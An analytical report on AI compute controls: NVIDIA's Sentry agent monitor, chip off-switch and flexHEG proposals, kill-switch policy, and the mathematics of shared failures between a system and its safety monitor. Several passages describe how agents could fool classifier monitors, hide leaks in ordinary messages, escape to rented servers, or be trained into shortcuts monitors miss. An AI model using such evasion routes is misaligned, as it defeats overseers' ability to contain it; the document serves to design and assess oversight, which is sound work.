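Sentry can read an agent's exchanges with its model, its requests to tools and services, and the host's records of running programs. A related program, DOCA Vault, covers files. The DPU presents network storage to the host as a local drive, so each request to open, read or write a file goes through the DPU. Vault combines the request with information from Argus about which process made it, so it could, for instance, let the program that serves a model read the weights but prevent an agent on the same machine from copying them.

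Sentry doesn't observe the computation inside a GPU, because Argus reads host memory and the model's weights and intermediate results are mostly in the GPU's own memory. If the agent uses another company's model, the GPUs may be in a different data centre. Sentry can read a plan that the model sends to the harness, but it can't detect one that never leaves the GPU.

Inside a rack, GPUs exchange most of their data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them, which bypasses the DPU. Between racks, much of the data goes through separate ConnectX-9 network cards. In NVIDIA's BlueField Astra arrangement, the DPU manages those cards and can control which machines are allowed to communicate. It can do this without reading everything the cards carry. The technology reseller WWT says that all Ethernet traffic between racks passes through a BlueField-4. Even if that is correct, traffic from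 a training run consists largely of numbers that GPUs need to combine their work, and a text classifier could extract little information from them.

This limits Sentry's use during training. It could detect an agent trying to reach the internet from a training environment, but not whether training was giving a model dangerous aims.

Argus keeps running if an attacker takes over the host, and the attacker can't simply switch it off. But it relies on records that the host's operating system maintains, and an attacker with full control of that system might alter the records or move them to where the map doesn't point. Argus also reads selected pieces of memory at intervals, so it could miss a program that starts and finishes between two readings.

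An agent can also do harm through requests that all look legitimate. If its job is to send reports to customers, it could put a trade secret into one of them, perhaps disguised as ordinary text. Sentry would have access to the whole message, but to stop the leak it would have to detect that the message contained the secret. As with the forklift, the monitor can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow the harm.

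### Containment speed and detection

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds, but Sentry must first detect a problem. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a test of how many attacks Sentry detects, how long detection takes or how often it quarantines a harmless agent.

Containing an AI agent a few milliseconds sooner can matter, because a BlueField-4's 800-gigabit-per-second network connection carries a gigabyte in 10 milliseconds at full speed, although one agent would rarely have the connection to itself. But if a classifier takes a minute to recognise a slow leak of data, containing it in one millisecond rather than 10 makes little difference.

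False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. According to NVIDIA, one rack of Vera processors can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each makes one request a minute, that is about 16 million requests a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one request in 100,000 would interrupt roughly 160 harmless agents a day on that rack. If the operator had a person review each alarm before Sentry acted, containment would no longer take milliseconds.

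The classifiers are probably the easiest part to fool. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that attackers routinely subvert setups in which one language model judges another's actions. One method is to hide the attack in ordinary work, such as installing a malicious package. Moving a classifier to a DPU prevents an agent from switching it off, but the agent can still deceive it because the classifier must read what the agent writes. A classifier may also share blind spots with the model it judges.

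Faster hardware could make it practical to run more classifiers inline. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced that security companies had run agent-safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX system. This figure does not measure the models' accuracy.

Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice-president of enterprise AI, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026). This is plausible if the agents' traffic had to pass through a DPU with rules blocking the addresses they attacked. But OpenAI also thought its test environment was secure, and a badly configured Sentry could leave the same gap. Boitano declined to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the system to monitor their training runs. NVIDIA had its own interest in the example because it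 had agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

### An off-switch spread across the chip

An agent guard is little help if someone steals the accelerators, because the thief can run them without the DPU. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a control that would be much harder to remove. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without recent authorisation, the blocks would not perform those operations.

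When a block needs authorisation, it generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. The public key can only verify licences, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find a key that can sign them.

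A valid licence increases a counter called the usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation that the block permits. When it returns to zero, the block stops permitting operations. This is a dead man's switch, a device that acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to an offline chip in an unknown location.

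The nonce prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences and 128-bit nonces, which gives a new nonce roughly a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an old one:

*36 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.*

He assumes a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip, and two licences per block per day for five years. Those numbers actually give 3.6 trillion licences, so the risk would be ten times smaller still.

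Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Having so many blocks is the main defence against physical attack. An attacker might disrupt one block with a sudden voltage change or edit its wiring with a focused ion beam, but would have to do this thousands of times without damaging the chip. Petrie therefore argues that the design reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, who have to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

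Using multiple blocks protects against attacks that have to defeat each block separately. It doesn't help against a systematic fault, such as a mistake in the signature check that lets one forging method unlock every block with fake licences. Petrie accepts this and suggests mixing several block designs, including some with different cryptography and some with none.

One design without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret, and on average would have to guess 25 of the next 50. Petrie estimates that this would take 2²⁵ guesses, which is about a year at one guess per second.

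This estimate seems too optimistic. An attacker who could restart the block and get a new nonce before each guess would sometimes get one that mostly asked for known bits. Each of the 50 bits has a one-half chance of being known, and the attacker guesses half the unknown ones correctly, so the chance of success on each attempt is

*(½ + ½ × ½)⁵⁰ = (¾)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.*

At one attempt a second, an attempt succeeds after about 20 days on average. Requiring more bits in each licence or storing a longer secret could restore the security margin. The example shows why a backup that uses a different mechanism needs as much checking as the main design.

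Some problems arise outside the chip. Anyone who stole the authoriser's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key were lost, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use a key.

The switch would also be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. An authoriser who withheld the next licence might wait days for the chip to halt. With the one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested, the chip would halt much sooner, but a two-minute network fault could shut down a data centre.

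Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace older chips, and that the proposal would need the cooperation of leading chip designers. Operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, since a malicious chip could hide stolen data in them. Petrie reports no prototype of the design.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

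*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes a design closer to the safety processors in cars. The design, called flexHEG, pairs an accelerator with an auxiliary "guarantee processor" and seals both, along with the accelerator's memory, in a tamper-proof enclosure. One guarantee processor could also manage several accelerators in a shared enclosure.

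The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, and some of the accelerator's internal state. This would include data that Sentry can't read, such as traffic between GPUs in different enclosures. The processor could sign statements about what the accelerator had done, or enforce rules. For example, if two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each could ask for signed evidence that the other's chips had stayed within the limit.

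If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys, so the chip can no longer produce signed statements that anyone would trust. A stricter version could also blow large numbers of microscopic fuses in the accelerator to disable it permanently. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip, so this version would need very reliable sensors.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate functions. This makes both simpler to design, and lets different parties design and manufacture them if neither side trusts a single supplier. The guarantee processor should also resist physical attacks that get through the enclosure. Rules that involve time require a reliable clock, but Petrie's security blocks don't need one because they count operations.

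Ideally, the processor would have an open-source, standard design that rival countries could inspect for themselves. But a mistake everyone overlooked would be in every enclosure that used the design. Flexible rules add another risk, because whoever can update the firmware can change what the processor permits.

A guarantee processor could probably count operations or check that a program had an approved signature, but deciding whether a model's output was part of a cyberattack would be much harder, even with access to every byte.

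### The case against kill switches in chips

NVIDIA stated its opposition in August 2025, when some US policymakers were proposing hardware controls for exported chips and Chinese officials suspected that NVIDIA's chips already contained them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published his response soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

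Reber wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He listed uses including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Stopping the chip in these systems may itself be dangerous. A kill switch intended for AI laboratories could end up in a hospital if both buy the same chip.

Reber's main security argument is that a built-in control is a permanent weakness. If an attacker learns how to trigger it, the owner may have no way to remove it, and the same method may work on every chip of that model. In the terms used earlier, the control would create a coupling factor between otherwise independent machines. One stolen key or design mistake could shut down many of them at once.

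His historical example was the Clipper chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could defeat the government's access while still using the encryption. The built-in access therefore created a security risk for honest users without reliably constraining anyone else.

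Reber also objected to giving an outsider control over something the customer has bought. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Foreign customers might not trust a chip that Washington could disable, and could buy from a rival country instead. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in this argument because it would lose sales, but there would also be fewer chips that the switch could disable.

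NVIDIA accepts controls that the user chooses. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* summarises the company's position as preferring secure software features that users control to permanent hardware flaws. Sentry fits this position reasonably well because it is optional, runs on a separate chip, and lets the customer set the rules, although news reports call it a hardware kill switch.

These objections are most convincing against a secret command that could disable any GPU remotely. Petrie's design has no such command, its authorisation scheme could be public, and stealing the signing key would let someone run chips but not stop them. An attacker could still cause a mass shutdown by destroying the keys or blocking licences for long enough, and a government that controlled the authoriser could do so by withholding licences. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work on every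 affected chip. Petrie thinks that ordinary chip-testing methods can reduce that risk, but manufacturers already use these methods and still publish errata.

User control doesn't help when the user is the threat. A smuggler won't install Sentry, and a laboratory that has decided to ignore a safety agreement can rewrite Sentry's rules. Advocates of an off-switch would accept some risk to reliability to cover these cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely such cases are and on whether chip designers can keep the switch out of hardware for hospitals and air-traffic control.

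### Matching the shutdown to the incident

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Kill Switches*, which sets out policymakers' options for shutdown at levels ranging from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions cause more disruption to people uninvolved in the incident.

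The organisation with technical control at a given level may not be the one that built or owns the AI system. Anyone ordering a shutdown therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can do that and how to contact them. If finding this out takes a day, a fast switch saves little time. The person ordering the shutdown also needs a way to confirm that it worked.

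Suppose an agent attacks an outside website from a server with a BlueField-4. If Sentry detects the attack, it can quarantine that agent and leave the server's other work running. An off-switch in the GPUs would be a poor choice here because it would stop every user of those chips and might take days. It also might not affect the right chips if the model is running in another company's data centre.

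If the agent has already copied its harness to rented servers elsewhere, Sentry on the original machine can't quarantine the copies. The companies renting out those servers could shut them down, or the model's developer could cut off the agent's access to the model, if they knew about the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues expect escaped agents to require a combination of broader measures and more coordination. If the agent had also stolen the model's weights, withholding chip licences might help, but the authoriser would need to know which chips were running them or withhold licences from many innocent users.

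For stolen accelerators, the advantages are reversed. A delay of several days matters little, and the goal is to stop the entire chip. Sentry sits outside the accelerator, which helps protect it from an agent on the host but also makes it easy for a thief to remove.

The two devices also fail differently. If a BlueField-4 fails, agents on that node should lose their only path to the model, while other nodes continue. If a licensing service goes down and nobody restores it, every chip that depends on it will run out of authorisation.

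## The mathematics of failures that two processors share

For an AI system with a safety processor to cause harm, the main compute has to do something dangerous and the safety processor has to miss it. The chance of harm on any one occasion is therefore

*P(harm) = P(main compute goes wrong) × P(safety processor misses it, given that the main compute went wrong).*

This equation holds for any two machines. A manufacturer can seldom measure the second factor, the probability that the safety processor fails when the main compute has failed, because the main compute so rarely fails. The safety processor's average failure rate is much easier to measure, but using it instead assumes that the two failures are independent, so that one makes the other neither more nor less likely.

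Suppose each processor fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both processors fail on one occasion in a million. If whatever makes the main processor fail also makes the safety processor fail one time in ten, both fail on one occasion in 10,000. If they always fail together, both fail on one occasion in 1,000, and the safety processor adds no protection. Each processor's own failure rate is the same in all three cases, so testing the processors separately can't show which case applies.

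### Shared causes in redundant hardware

The usual model for hardware starts with a single channel, a complete path that can detect a problem and put the machine into a safe state. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and stay hidden until engineers test the channel, which they do every T hours. The chance that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this chance over the test interval to get λT/2, called the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD.

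If a channel fails once per million hours on average (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour) and is tested yearly (T = 8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about one failure in 230 demands.

With a second channel that can also stop the machine by itself, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². This averages (λT)²/3 over the interval, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 1/170 of the average for one channel.

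Multiplying the two channels' averages would have given (λT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken just before the yearly test. Their shared test date is therefore a coupling factor. If engineers instead tested one channel halfway between tests of the other, the PFD would fall to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ without extra hardware.

The beta-factor model adds shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures disable both channels at once and that the rest strike separately. The safety consultancy exida gives the simplified formula:

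*PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.*

The second term has the same form as the PFD of a single channel, because a shared failure needs to happen only once. The table uses the same failure rate and yearly tests.

| β | Separate failures | Shared failures | Total PFD | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times |
| 1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 times |
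| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 times |
| 25% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 times |

Even at a β of 1%, shared failures contribute more than separate ones. A second channel can make the machine safer by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten when β is 10%, however good the channel is.

More frequent testing mostly reduces the smaller term, the one for separate failures. Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut that term by a factor of 144 but the shared-failure term by only 12. Automatic diagnostics help more than frequent testing. In the full formula in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), an undetected shared failure lasts half the test interval on average, or 4,380 hours with yearly tests, while a detected one lasts only until someone repairs it. If repairs take eight hours, detection cuts that failure's contribution by a factor of about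 550. This is why the constantly switching error pin on NVIDIA's safety island is valuable.

To reduce false alarms, a designer might require both channels to agree before stopping the machine. The system then misses a demand if either channel is broken, so with no shared causes the PFD is 8.8 × 10⁻³, twice that of a single channel. Shared causes slightly lower the PFD of this arrangement, as exida points out. With a β of 10%, it is 8.3 × 10⁻³, because some failures that would have disabled the protection at two separate times now happen together.

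The safety processor monitors the accelerator rather than serving as an interchangeable second channel, but β still limits the protection it can provide. If 10% of the accelerator's failures also disable the safety processor, the second factor in the equation for harm is at least 10%, even if the safety processor never fails on its own.

### Beta values for a single chip

Engineers rarely have enough failures to measure β for a new design, so they usually estimate it from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) describes one scoring method. An assessor grades the design from A to E in eight categories, adds up the points for each grade and divides the total by 51,000 to get β. The result ranges from 0.001 for a design with the best grade in every category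 to 0.3 for one with the worst. Based on the table above, a second channel is nearly ideal at the low end of that range and nearly useless at the high end, so the assessor's judgement matters a great deal.

The general industrial standard is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times stricter than the one below. For a safety function that rarely has to act, a PFD of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ meets SIL 4. With a β of 10%, the same hardware meets only SIL 3, and with 25% only SIL 2.

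According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the standard lists a β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors. For two channels on one chip, the standard only requires a β below 25%, which Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) calls high by comparison. The designer starts from a basic value and adjusts it using two tables, one of measures that raise β and one of measures that lower it.

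A chip must also meet some fixed requirements. *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) lists several, and was published by IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, which helped draft the rules. Each channel needs its own block of silicon, with a minimum distance between blocks and, for example, its own power supply. Each also needs diagnostics that catch at least 60% of its dangerous failures and respond when a defect heats the chip. These measures address the shared silicon, heat and power of a safety island fairly directly.

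The 25% limit on β seems less arbitrary when compared with the limits on total failures. SIL 3 allows a continuously operating safety function about 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. If a quarter of failures affect both channels, each channel can fail up to 400 times per billion hours before shared failures alone reach that limit. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues on these grounds that the limit on β should depend on the chip, and that a β above 25% is acceptable if the failure rate is below 400 per billion hours. By the same arithmetic, a channel with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 failures per billion hours, would need a β below 10%.

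Kanekawa also calculates that redundancy on one chip could reach SIL 4. However, Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes a note in the standard saying it is "not feasible" to address every effect within a single chip with enough confidence for that level. The calculation treats β as a known number, while the note implies that engineers may be unable to list all the ways two circuits on one chip might fail together. The note seems more persuasive for a new accelerator with tens of billions of transistors and no service history.

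Putting both channels on one chip lowers the total failure rate, which β does not measure. Under the reliability tables that Analog Devices uses, a chip with 500,000 transistors fails 70 times per billion hours, so two fail 140 times in total. One chip with a million transistors fails only 80 times, partly because it has fewer external connections that can fail. If each half of that chip accounts for 40 failures and β is 25%, shared failures occur 10 times per billion hours. Two separate chips with a β of 10% have 7 shared failures in the same time, which is better, but not by much. With a β of 2%, they would be about seven times better than the single chip, so the choice depends on β, which engineers mostly estimate from checklists.

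The rules for single chips also have a gap that affects safety islands. They seem to be written for two identical processors in lockstep, and Analog Devices says they contain no guidance on independence between a circuit and the on-chip diagnostics that check it. The company, which sells chips with such diagnostics, argues that the diagnostics usually differ in design from the circuit and so are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. It adds that interference, overheating or a bad power supply would probably affect a separate chip too. But it reports that some outside assessors insist on a separate chip for watchdogs and power monitors, which have to work when everything else has failed.

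The standard's method for estimating β covers only hardware-related failures, according to IEC's catalogue description. A reader commenting on an Analog Devices blog calls the contribution of systematic faults "generally considered unquantifiable". A β of 2% for two well-separated chips therefore doesn't account for bugs in code that both run.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software doesn't wear out, so a model of its failures has to start from its inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, that when several teams write a program from the same requirements, the versions do not in general fail independently, even if the teams have no contact.

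Suppose a large population of teams each write a version of the same program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of teams whose version fails on x. This fraction is close to zero for an easy input, but might be a third for an input that is subtly difficult. The probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ].

Now pick two versions at random. For any one input, the teams' separate work does make the failures independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

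*P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).*

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second term can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The prediction is exact only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, versions fail on a tenth of those, and nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and independence predicts that two fail together on one in a million. But the true figure is

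*0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,*

or one in 10,000. A failure in one version reveals that the input was hard, and on a hard input the other version has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. Both versions are very reliable, and the prediction is still wrong by a factor of 100. It is the uneven difficulty that matters, and a low failure rate doesn't rule that out.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, in which no input makes more than 10% of versions fail and the average version fails on about one input in 5,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it would take seventeen. They had to invent the spread of difficulty across inputs because nobody had measured one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment a year later became the best-known test of independence.

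Adding versions can make a voting system worse. If 60% of teams make the same kind of mistake on some input, a larger group of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority. A safety processor that can stop the machine by itself avoids this problem because the main compute can't outvote it. However, it will also stop the machine over its own false alarms.

The result is an average over many pairs of versions, so the two versions in a particular pair might never fail on the same input. To show that it has such a pair, a manufacturer would need evidence about that specific pair, which keeping the teams apart doesn't provide.

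Shared testing can reduce the benefit of a second version. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Bev Littlewood of City University London and a colleague examine how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each version also fails on one in 1,000 of the easy inputs. Each version then fails on about two inputs in 1,000, and when one fails, the other fails too about 5% of the time. If both teams debug with the same tests, which expose all the easy failures and none of the hard ones, each version fails about half as often. But the chance that both fail together hardly changes, so when one fails, the other now fails too about 10% of the time.

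In the limiting case, the specification itself demands the wrong response to some input x. Every version that follows it fails on x, so θ(x) is 1 and extra versions don't help. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, says that diversity therefore has limited value against requirements errors, and that it always adds complexity.

### Deliberate differences in method

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of teams. In 1989 Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions that developers produce by deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, gives the result:

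*P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).*

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and two versions can then fail together less often than independence predicts. Testing two hardware channels half a year apart has the same effect, because each is freshly tested when the other is most likely to be broken.

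Suppose method A fails on a tenth of one set of hard inputs, and method B on a tenth of another set. Each set makes up 1% of all inputs. If the sets don't overlap, the two versions never fail together. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together on

*0.005 × 0.1² = 5 × 10⁻⁵*

of inputs, which is 50 times the prediction under independence. Partial diversity has therefore removed only half of the joint failures that two versions using the same method would have.

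Since the probability of joint failure can't fall below zero, the covariance in this example can't be lower than minus one in a million, but it can be as high as almost one in 1,000. A designer who assumes independence can therefore overestimate the probability of joint failure by at most one in a million, but can underestimate it by nearly a thousand times as much.

Rushby applies the same reasoning to a working system and its monitor, and warns that the covariance is hard to estimate. An accelerator running a neural network and a safety processor checking a few simple limits certainly use different methods, but the monitor's limited job can itself create a positive covariance. For instance, NVIDIA's camera check never detects when the network overlooks a person in a clear picture. θ_B is 1 on such inputs, and a system with working cameras is most likely to go wrong on them.

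### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

In most of these models, a safety case needs a number that nobody can measure well. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an exception. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. Either channel can put the system into a safe state.

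Perfection here means that the software will never fail in operation. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, judges this against the safety claims for the whole system, not the software's specification. An assessor can be uncertain whether B is perfect and might conclude, after mathematical proofs and extensive testing, that there is a 1% chance it isn't.

If B is perfect, the system can't fail. For the system to fail, A must fail on the current demand and B must be imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard input can make A more likely to fail, but it can't make B's code any less perfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

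*P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).*

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If we knew only that B fails on 1% of demands, we couldn't multiply the two numbers this way, because B's failures could include every demand on which A fails.

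The bound can be too low if the assessor's beliefs about A's failure probability and B's chance of being imperfect depend on each other, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the team understood the hazards, and in that case accepts the figures above. If the team misunderstood them, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the assessor's average figures for A and B gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the figures within each case first, then taking the weighted average, gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, over four times higher. Shared doubts about the two channels raise the bound in the same way that shared difficulty raises the probability of joint failure in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

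An assessor also needs some basis for the 1%. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* examines one possible source, the record of similar earlier products. This could work for a watchdog whose design has barely changed over several generations of cars. It works much less well for a data-centre monitor if its firmware and rules change every month, because each change could introduce a fault.

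This result is a strong argument for keeping a safety processor simple. A circuit that cuts the power when a temperature passes a limit, or one that closes a network port when a counter reaches zero, could plausibly be perfect. A classifier that reads an agent's messages for signs of bad intent is expected to make some mistakes, so its chance of being imperfect is practically 1, and the bound guarantees only that the whole system is no worse than channel A. Even a perfect program needs working hardware, so shared physical failures, with their β, must be added to the bound.

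### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that inputs arrive by chance, and average over them. Eckhardt and Lee state this assumption. To show why a model needs some assumption about inputs, they describe a component as "totally unreliable" if it receives only inputs on which it fails. An attacker could cause this by choosing those inputs.

Suppose two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which might be acceptable in ordinary use. An attacker with a copy of both can try random inputs until one defeats them both, which takes about 10,000 attempts, or about 100 if the attacker knows which 1% of inputs are hard. Even if the versions failed together on only one input in a million, a computer testing 1,000 inputs a second would need about 17 minutes. The attacker can then reuse that input on every machine that runs the same software, and the probability of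 harm each time is close to 1.

Diversity still makes the search longer, and if the two versions share no failures, the search never succeeds. Secrecy also helps, because an agent that has no copy of the monitor has to experiment on the real one. If each attempt has a one-in-100 chance of success, the agent will almost certainly set off an alarm first. This protects the system only if the operator acts quickly on the first alarm and the agent can't start again under another name.

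Physical attackers change the meaning of β in a similar way. A β of 1% for two chips on one power supply might mean that 99% of random faults affect only one chip. Someone who controls the supply can keep trying voltage dips of different depths and lengths until a dip disables both chips.

A search can also be unintentional. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks and penalise it for setting off the monitor, training favours harmful shortcuts that the monitor misses over ones it catches. The monitor's failure rate may then be far higher on the trained model than in tests on an earlier one.

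An attacker weakens Littlewood and Rushby's bound less than the others. The attacker can raise the chance that channel A fails to 1, but no input defeats a perfect channel B, so the chance of harm is at most the chance that B is imperfect. If that chance is 1%, there is a 99% chance that no input will ever get past the monitor and a 1% chance that every copy has a flaw that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. The 1% is therefore no longer the fraction of attacks that succeed.

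## Experiments on programs written by separate teams and on separate AI models

How often two versions of a program fail on the same input depends on which inputs their authors find hard. Researchers can't derive that rate from theory, so they have given the same task to many people, and more recently to many AI models, and counted the shared failures.

### Twenty-seven versions of one missile program

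*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

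Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that a common set wouldn't filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs represented about 20 years of use, since a real radar would only occasionally detect anything unusual.

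The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate *P*, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Over *n* inputs, the expected number of shared failures is *nP*, which comes to about 126 for their programs. The real number, *K*, was ten times higher. They then calculated

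*z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),*

which measures how many standard deviations separate the real number from the expected one. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and theirs was 100.51.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared faults were not confined to students who had the same teachers. One California program failed on 97 inputs, and a Virginia program failed on 94 of the same inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

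One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by treating one point as a corner and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the corner point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had independently chosen the same sensible method and overlooked the same special case, and the specification did not cause the mistake.

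However, programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

### The criticisms and the 1990 reply

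N-version programming means running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who helped invent it, became the main critic of Knight and Leveson's experiment, along with several of his former students. They argued that it had tested a casual classroom process, with a six-page specification and too few acceptance tests. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams worked from a 64-page specification, each using a different programming language. Of the 82 faults UCLA removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

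Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, but conceded that UCLA might have chosen harder inputs. They also argued that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its teams less room to differ.

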